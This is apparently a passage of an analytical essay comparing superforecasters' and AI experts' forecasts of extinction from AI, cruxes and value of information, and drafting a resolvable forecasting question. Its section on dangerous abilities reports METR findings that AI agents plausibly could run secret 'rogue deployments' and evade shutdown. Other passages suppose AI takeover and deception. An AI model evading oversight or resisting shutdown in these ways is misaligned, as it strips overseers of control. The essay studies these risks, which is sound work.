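A superforecaster might give a low probability only because they doubt that anyone will build powerful AI this century. After the tournament, the organizers tested this by asking 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. They defined AGI much as the Future Fund did, as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or is equally transformative.

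| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Humans are extinct by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Humans are extinct by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the tournament's main results because it includes only people who answered the later survey.)

Without the condition, the experts' median was nine times the superforecasters' median. With it, the superforecasters' median rose more than fourfold and the experts' tripled, so the experts' was still six times as high. Different expectations about AGI therefore explain only a little of the gap. Those expectations didn't differ much anyway. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and AI experts gave 20%.

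The later deadline mattered more. Allowing another century tripled the superforecasters' answer but hardly changed the experts', which suggests that the superforecasters expected any disaster to unfold slowly. The comparison is imperfect because the conditional questions didn't specify the threshold of 5,000 survivors or name AI as the cause, so some people may have included extinction from pandemics or nuclear war.

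### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament had 59 questions, and critics suspected that many superforecasters had never looked closely at the case for worrying about AI. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants spent eight weeks on that topic alone.

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The skeptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned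 participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

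Each group could describe the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed at least one important gap. When the skeptics summarized the concerned position, they left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

The difference between the medians of 20% and 0.12% shows that disagreement can persist despite shared definitions and weeks of discussion. It doesn't show how divided specialists are in general, because the organizers chose these people for their disagreement. Some members of the two groups were also much closer than the medians suggest. The most worried skeptic finished at 2%, and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

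### How much of the gap do definitions explain?

The project also asked about broader outcomes and longer periods. One set of questions covered whether AI would cause any of three outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life ratings below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics | Concerned | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points | 167 |
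| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 points | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Broadening the outcome brings the two groups' forecasts much closer as a ratio but widens the gap in percentage points. Lengthening the period reduces both the ratio and the gap. If people argued about "AI catastrophe" without giving a deadline, a skeptic thinking about the next thousand years and a concerned person thinking about this century could easily report similar probabilities.

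The groups expected the danger at different times. The concerned group put 35% on a bad outcome before 2100, 3% on one in the following century and 1% on one after that. The skeptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These add up to nearly 40% instead of 30%, again because they are medians.)

Groups that give similar totals may also fear different outcomes. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would make people's lives much worse by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. But they gave only a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately kill everyone by then, compared with the concerned group's 12%. A broader definition would hide this 600-fold disagreement about the outcome closest to the one in the book.

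The effect of the "if" clause is harder to estimate. The skeptics and the concerned gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. If AI has to reach that level before it can cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's catastrophe forecast by these figures leaves the gap almost unchanged, at about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned.

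But many skeptics thought that such an AI would still need people for some important tasks and would have trouble acting in the physical world. They didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the concerned group's median was 2045. A stricter definition of superintelligence could therefore change the comparison a lot. Suppose a skeptic gives a 1% chance that an AI able to defeat humanity exists by 2100, and thinks only such an AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Her 0.12% forecast of catastrophe implies a 12% chance if someone builds one. The main question wasn't conditional on anyone building such an AI, so the 167-fold gap may greatly overstate the disagreement about the book's claim.

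### Measuring what would change someone's mind

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their probability for the larger claim. Each crux had to resolve by 2030 so that it would be useful soon. The project measured each one by its value of information, or how much uncertainty a person expects the answer to remove.

Let U be an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and C a "yes" to the candidate crux. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

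$$H(p)=-p\log_{10}p-(1-p)\log_{10}(1-p).$$

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. The value of information is the person's uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty they expect to have after learning the answer:

$$\text{VOI}=H(P(U))-\bigl[P(C)\,H(P(U\mid C))+P(\text{not }C)\,H(P(U\mid \text{not }C))\bigr].$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her 20% to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty is now 0.2173. It would be 0.2575 after a yes and 0.1888 after a no, so the average is

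$$0.35\times0.2575+0.65\times0.1888\approx0.2128.$$

For Alice, the value of information is about 0.0045, or 2% of her initial uncertainty. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of that uncertainty. Even the concerned group's best questions scored close to 2%.

A question about a dramatic event can score badly if the event is unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second much worse than the first. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question. Probability theory also limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their mind. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%.

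Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before deployment. Exact wording also mattered. Both groups thought it important whether AIs tend to seek power whatever their goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

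For each group, the most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from a large rise in superforecasters' estimates of extinction, and the concerned participants from seeing at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halve their estimates. If those researchers did, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic wouldn't move. Following trusted peers is sensible if people expect them to change their minds only for good reasons, but it also means that evidence that persuades one group may not persuade the other.

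### The question about dangerous abilities

The crux that most narrowed the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, or a similar evaluation group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%.

For a pair of participants in the middle of the results, Blake (the skeptic who wondered why an immortal AI would hurry) and the concerned participant Yael, the forecasts were:

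| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. The expected gap after 2030 is therefore about 21.7 points, one point smaller than now. On the project's own logarithmic measure, the expected reduction is 5.35%.

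The gap between the two would shrink only if evaluators failed to find the abilities, because several more years of progress without them would make Yael less worried. If evaluators did find them, the gap would widen. Concerned participants also disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to notice the abilities.

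By late 2026 some evidence supported answering yes, but METR's published findings from early in the year were not enough to justify that answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. But the agents couldn't make these deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the deployments as "minimal".

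An agent that secretly runs on its developer's computers for a while doesn't satisfy the crux, because it hasn't shown that it can cover its own costs outside the company or survive a serious effort to shut it down. Still, anyone who gave the question a 1% chance in 2023 should probably have raised that number. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

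Under this wording, evaluators decide how the question resolves, and they depend on companies for access. In METR's assessment, a company could withdraw without outsiders knowing if it did so before approving the use of its private information. The question could therefore resolve "no" even though the abilities existed, because an evaluator missed them or lacked permission to publish the evidence.

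### Finding better questions

A crux that removes 5% of a disagreement is disappointing after eight weeks, but it may be much better than the questions people usually discuss. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 75 forecasting questions, drawn from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person was asked which plausible events would most change their probability of extinction from AI, and in what order those events might happen.

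Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their minds. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two existing platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. If the two kinds were equally informative, that result would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions resolving later, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that result could more easily have arisen by chance.

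The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, had an average value of 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another new question, which scored 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take away important freedoms from many people by 2030, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

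This is good evidence that interviews can produce better cruxes, although the platforms weren't trying to find any. It is weaker evidence about what will change people's minds, because the eight raters were all fairly skeptical about AI risk, they answered quickly, and nobody can yet check whether they will update as they predicted. The larger question they were updating on also required AI to be a "proximate cause" of extinction, which is too narrow for the book's claim. lbiii (2024) posted a version of that question on Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100.

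The interviews were slow and expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do some of the work. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, give a reason for caution. They had models forecast the same event many times and looked for cruxes, meaning factual questions that the attempts disagreed on and that could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to name the cruxes in advance.

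The events were 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. For each one, the researchers pooled the cruxes from both methods, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels showing which method each crux came from. The real overlap was smaller than the shuffled overlap, so the model's list matched the other method's list less than chance would predict.

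For one game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over facts such as how often one team had forced turnovers in an earlier game. Some of the mismatch may come from this difference in level of detail. The main experiments also used small models, and stronger ones might be better at predicting where their own forecasts differ. Reading the reasoning from a single forecast helped, but it still missed many cruxes.

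The result can't be applied directly to people, who weren't part of the experiment. But the value of information also depends on people correctly predicting what would change their minds, and the 2023 project and the interviews accepted those predictions without testing them. A better test would be to ask the same forecasters again after some of the questions resolve.

### The newest forecasts

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, about catastrophes directly caused by AI that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

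| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 if progress was rapid. The experts attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, but about 30% if progress was slow.

The 10% forecast for rapid progress is close to the 12% unconditional forecast from the tournament's AI experts in 2022, although the panels differ. These figures are for catastrophe, which includes outcomes short of extinction. If a quarter of catastrophes ended in extinction, as the tournament experts' medians suggest, a 10% chance of catastrophe would mean a 2.5% chance of extinction. The rapid-progress condition is also weaker than the book's, because AI could meet it by only matching the best people.

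The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* looks closer to the book's claim. The user will_aldred (2024) posted it in July 2024. In July 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% chance from 168 forecasters, and the chance was still 1% in October.

That 1% is the median of forecasts that differ widely. When the question had only 70 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1.0% but a mean of 13.2%. If the lower half of the forecasters averaged no more than 1%, the upper half must have averaged at least 25%.

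The question starts from AGI instead of superintelligence, and its headline doesn't specify current methods or that AI causes the deaths. The five-year period may also be too short. Counting from Metaculus's median date for general AI, it would end in November 2035, shortly before the question is due to resolve on January 1, 2036. But in another Metaculus question, the median date for the last human's death, if an AI catastrophe caused extinction before 2300, was February 2046, about ten years later.

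The other questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the series that includes this one, assume that AGI hasn't caused extinction unless they indicate otherwise. A forecast of 8.79 billion people five years after AGI, for example, is therefore no evidence that AGI will be safe.

### Do track records help?

If one group has predicted AI progress better so far, perhaps people should trust its long-range forecasts more. The tournament offers a partial test. Rosenberg and colleagues note that its superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and its experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts expected $65 million. Training GPT-4 had probably cost around $60 million by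 early 2023.

The experts were closer both times. But in this kind of test, forecasts of slow progress can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts of fast progress. An event in 2025 can refute "not before 2035", while a wrong prediction of a breakthrough by 2030 can't be refuted until 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared more of the tournament's short-range forecasts with events in 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. People's accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to their estimates of long-range risk, so the record gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

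Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a public bet on whether an AI would win gold at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. An AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky was closer, though neither had thought it likely. If they had given exactly 8% and 16%, the result would have been twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, and someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor him by two to one on questions of this kind.

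The bet's outcome is modest evidence about how quickly AI improves. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, since the bet was about mathematics and Christiano also worries about AI risk. The two bettors had also discussed whether an AI could solve the olympiad's hardest problem, which Christiano considered even less likely. Neither company's system solved the hardest problem, the sixth, in 2025.

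LEAP's experts were more optimistic about mathematics, but the next big result still came early. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is reasonable. But an expert who spread that 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about a 5% chance of a solution by September 2026.

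How much these surprises should change a low extinction forecast depends on the reasons behind it. The skeptics in the 2023 project gave a 12% chance to a bad outcome from AI between 2100 and 2200. If AI is developing a century faster than they assumed, much of that 12% should move to this century. But a skeptic who mainly doubts that an AI could reach every remote village has much less reason to change their forecast because an AI solved a problem about fluids.

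## What would a resolvable version of the claim look like?

None of these surveys asked about the book's claim itself. The question below covers every part of that claim. It is our own draft, and no platform has posted it.

### A draft question

A resolvable version could ask, "If someone builds a superintelligence with current methods by the end of 2100, will it kill everyone within five years?" A system counts as a superintelligence if, before January 1, 2101 (UTC), it becomes able to outperform the best human at 95% or more of 200 kinds of mental work, which a nine-member panel lists before the question opens. It must excel at strategic planning, persuasion and AI research. A secret system counts. The system was built with current methods if it is a neural network that gained most of its abilities through automated training on large amounts of data, and its makers failed the panel's latest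 yearly prediction test. To pass, a developer must publish forecasts before training a system, correctly predict what it can do and how it behaves in hard cases that outsiders choose, and have human staff who can explain the forecasts. A developer that skips the test fails it. The question resolves yes if fewer than 5,000 humans are alive at any point in the five years after the system reaches the threshold, and no otherwise. The deaths count only if at least 5,000 people would have survived had the system taken no action. Supporters of the book's claim choose three panel members, critics choose three, and those six choose the rest. Members may not bet on the question, and decisions need six votes. The panel annuls the question if no system meets both the ability and methods requirements by the deadline, if something else wipes out humanity first, or if six members can't agree on whether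 a system qualifies. Captives count as alive, but frozen people don't, and digital copies count only if the people freely chose to become digital. Killings that a person orders the system to carry out count as the system's. If several systems qualify, the question is about the first, and the panel opens a new copy for each later one.

The 95% quantifies the "almost" in the book's working definition of superintelligence. The three skills are required because an AI without them would have trouble overpowering anyone. Secret systems count because an AI might kill everyone before its makers announce it. The 2100 deadline matches the tournament's, which makes the answers easier to compare.

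The methods clause uses a description to identify the technique, and adds a test because a description can't show how well anyone understands the technique. Human staff have to explain the forecasts because the "present" understanding that the book refers to is what people understood in 2025.

With a threshold of 5,000 survivors, judges don't have to prove that nobody is left alive. Five years gives an AI time to build the factories it would need to replace human workers. The cause rule covers a nuclear war that an AI tricks governments into starting, but not an asteroid strike. Both camps choose judges because neither would trust a panel picked by the other, and the six-vote rule stops either camp from deciding alone. Annulment means that forecasters neither gain nor lose if nobody ever tests the claim.

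Captives count as alive. Frozen people count as dead because judges couldn't know whether anyone will ever revive them, and people copied by force count as dead because the copying would kill the original person. Killings on human orders count because the claim is about who dies, regardless of who gave the order. Each copy of the question covers one system, so it can close after five years.

### Five histories

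One way to check a draft is to invent some futures and see how it resolves in each.

| History | How the draft resolves | Does this match the book's intent? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer passes the prediction test in 2059 and builds a safe superintelligence in 2060 | Annulled after 2100, unless someone else builds one with current methods | Yes |
| A developer scales up a language model until it qualifies in 2045, and ten years later it has killed nobody | No, in 2050 | Yes |
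| In 2038, before any superintelligence exists, a weaker AI helps a cult make a virus that kills six billion people | Stays open | Mostly |
| A superintelligence built with current methods takes control in 2045 and keeps everyone alive without any power | No, in 2050 | Only the literal wording |
| Nobody builds a superintelligence by the end of 2100 | Annulled | Yes |

In the first history, the panel rated the developer before anyone knew that the system was safe, so the outcome couldn't affect the rating. The claim doesn't cover this system, so annulment is right. The book's title would still be false, because it covers systems built with any method.

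The history with the scaled-up language model clearly resolves against the claim, but the five-year limit could also produce a wrong answer. If the same AI had only been waiting and killed everyone in 2057, the "no" from 2050 would still stand.

The cult's virus doesn't test a claim about superintelligence. The three billion or so survivors would probably see it as proof that the authors were broadly right about AI, but the question would stay open because someone could still build a superintelligence. If the virus had killed everyone, the question would be void because nobody would be left to build one.

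The fourth history is the worst mismatch. A "no" sounds like good news, but here it describes a world in which humanity has lost control of its future. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has a similar problem. One of its options is "Benign superintelligence", which stood at 30%. The creator later explained that this option wins if a superintelligence exists and humanity survives, even if the AI is malign or has killed many people. The option "AI winter", at 42%, wins if people are alive and politics hasn't significantly restrained AI, even if superintelligence still looks close. Someone who reads only the labels would learn very little from these prices. (The market also asks traders to imagine January 1, 2035, but resolves almost a year later, on December 30.)

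If nobody builds a superintelligence, the draft gives neither side any credit. That is fair to the forecasters, but people may have held back because they believed the book. The book would then have had its intended effect without its claim ever being proved right.

### Four questions instead of one

Two changes to the draft deal with most of these mismatches. One drops the methods clause, so that the question covers the first superintelligence however it was built, and the other replaces extinction with takeover, so that the question is about control. The takeover version could resolve yes if, within the five years, AI systems that nobody meant to put in charge could kill most people and no government could stop them or shut them down. Extinction would also count, so that the takeover version covers every case the extinction version does.

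Forecasters would answer all four combinations. Maya, whose beliefs appeared in earlier examples, would fill in the grid like this:

| | Everyone dies | AI takeover or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods | 45% | 90% |
| Any methods | 15% | 30% |

In each row, the number on the right can't be lower than the one on the left, so a forecaster who breaks this rule has made a mistake. The columns have no such rule. "Any methods" is an average over old and new methods, and it is lower than "current methods" only for people who expect new methods to be safer. Maya expects a quarter of builders to use today's methods, so her answers also reveal what she thinks of the others. If x is her probability that everyone dies when the builders use newer methods, then

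$$0.25\times 45\% + 0.75\,x = 15\%,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 5\%.$$

Separate rows have a precedent in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, which recommends that people give at least two numbers, one for doom if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques and one for doom all things considered. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could greatly overstate the risk, and expected people to quote it as if it were the second. Publishing the whole grid every time would make that misquotation less likely, though a journalist could still pick the largest number.

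The choice of outcome can matter just as much. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarizes the views of an anonymous computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI lab. The professor gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. Either number alone would misrepresent what the professor expects.

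Four questions is a compromise, since a grid could also have separate cells for misuse, longer deadlines and different thresholds. In 2021, Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. In 2023 he made a far more detailed chart of people's views, which the post on P(doom) describes as too complex for anything but an occasional survey.

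### Where the public views fit

Few public statements fit this grid, because people rarely state both a condition and an outcome. A cell in the table below has an entry only if the person's own words match that cell.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Shlegeris | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods, everyone dies | "Very high probability" | "Quite sympathetic", no number | Empty |
| Current methods, takeover or extinction | Empty | Empty | Empty |
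| Any methods, everyone dies | Empty | Not persuaded, no number | Empty |
| Any methods, takeover or extinction | Empty | Well below the authors' view, no number | Empty |
| A number that fits no cell | At least 95% (Soares) | None | 1–10% |

Yudkowsky and Soares belong in the first cell because their claim has a methods clause and is about everyone dying. Soares repeated both parts in The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025). He said that if developers use anything remotely like today's technology, the most likely outcome is that "literally everybody on earth will die", and confirmed that this included people in the remote Amazon. "Most likely" could mean 51%, or less if there are more than two possible outcomes, so the phrase from the book's website is more informative.

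Yudkowsky and Soares's cell for takeover with current methods is empty, but their answer there can't be lower than their answer for extinction. The "any methods" cells are harder to guess. The book's title has no methods clause, but they may have left it out to keep the title short. Shlegeris reads them as confident that better methods wouldn't change the result.

Soares has also put the chance of human extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a news item based on an interview in *The Times*. This estimate doesn't fit either row, because AI methods are changing quickly and current trends could lead to a superintelligence built with either today's methods or new ones. The article adds that Geoffrey Hinton shares Soares's view, on the grounds that both signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction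 to be reduced. But Hinton's own estimate is 10–20%, and someone with either estimate could sign such a statement.

Shlegeris has no numbers in the table because *I enjoyed most of IABIED* gives none. He is sympathetic to the claim with the methods clause, but has doubts about whether a takeover would kill everyone. He isn't persuaded of the book's thesis without the clause, and says he disagrees strongly with the authors about the probability of AI takeover. He would instead support the claim that it is "pretty unclear whether we will survive or not", which could describe a probability anywhere from perhaps 20% to 80%.

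In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at 1% to 10%, which he called optimistic compared with others who are very worried about AI. The interviewer had asked about misaligned AI taking over, so the closest cell is takeover with any methods. But MacAskill didn't assume that someone builds a superintelligence, and he gave no deadline. If he thought that only a superintelligence could cause such a catastrophe, and that there was an 80% chance of someone building one, his range given that someone does would be 1.25% to 12.5%. With a 50% chance, it would be 2% to 20%. Existential risk can also include losses that involve neither takeover nor extinction, and MacAskill has since said that the figure depends on how the term is defined.

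MacAskill's 10% and Soares's 95% are answers to different questions, so the 85-point difference doesn't measure how much the two men disagree, though they probably do disagree a great deal.

### What the draft loses

The draft can test the book's prediction, but it can't replace the book's warning. "Everyone dies" is easy to remember, while a paragraph about neural networks and six-vote majorities is too long and technical to work as an urgent warning. The draft also closes the question if AI development is halted, an outcome the authors would consider a success.

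The questions can also miss some of the feared outcomes. If an AI sterilizes everyone and waits, the extinction question resolves no after five years. The takeover question would probably catch this case, but judges would have to decide what an AI could do if it tried, and whether people had meant to put it in charge. Neither question covers a future in which humans keep control and use AI to build a permanent dictatorship.

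Agreeing on judges may be the hardest part. The draft assumes that the book's critics could choose three people as a group, but critics object to different things. A commenter on Shlegeris's review recalls Soares wishing that readers who accept all but one part of the book would argue with readers who reject a different part. Shlegeris replied that his main complaints are very similar to those of MacAskill and the journalist Kelsey Piper. The commenter then compared what the three had written and couldn't find a specific point that they all made. Shlegeris said they hold similar views but emphasized different disagreements. Even if so, three such critics might vote differently on whether a developer had passed the prediction test.

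A panel might also have to last until 2105. People today have no basis for trusting or distrusting its later members, who might rely on AI for advice about AI.

### Does precision distract from policy?

Some people think this effort would be better spent on deciding what to do. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's dislike of P(doom), one commenter describes an argument about the value of free speech that went nowhere until the commenter suggested specific rules for social media, and then both people quickly agreed. Another commenter avoids putting numbers in posts because about half of the comments would then be about the number.

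Both have a point, but sometimes the right policy depends on which question a number answers. Suppose a government will ban a type of AI project only if it has more than a 20% chance of killing everyone, because enforcing the ban against a rival country could start a war. The government trusts Maya's forecasts and is considering two laws:

- **A narrow ban** covers superintelligence projects that use current methods. Maya's probability for these is 45%, so the government should pass it.
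- **A blanket ban** covers every superintelligence project. Her probability is 15%, so the government should reject it.

A minister might ban everything after hearing only the 45%, or nothing after hearing only the 15%. Either choice would be wrong by the government's own standard. The only extra projects that the blanket ban covers and the narrow ban doesn't are those that use newer methods, which Maya thinks have a 5% chance of killing everyone. If another forecaster answered 45% in both rows, the government would have a good reason to ban everything.

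The narrow ban also depends on inspectors who can tell new methods from old ones. If half of the projects that they let through were secretly using current methods, the average risk of those projects would be

$$0.5\times 45\% + 0.5\times 5\% = 25\%,$$

which is above the government's limit. Maya could then support a blanket ban without changing any of her answers in the grid.

Risk estimates can also affect how people divide their effort. MacAskill says that the lower someone thinks the risk of AI takeover is, the more important other problems become by comparison, such as small groups using AI to seize power. But he adds that some people who put the risk at 70% also support his work on those problems, so a forecast alone doesn't determine anyone's priorities.

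Some policies don't need the grid. Shlegeris rejects the book's thesis and prefers relatively incremental measures to the restrictions it proposes, but he thinks people should demand "an extremely low probability of extinction" from AI developers. Under that standard, even Maya's 5% for newer methods would be far too high, and the government wouldn't have to decide which methods count as current.
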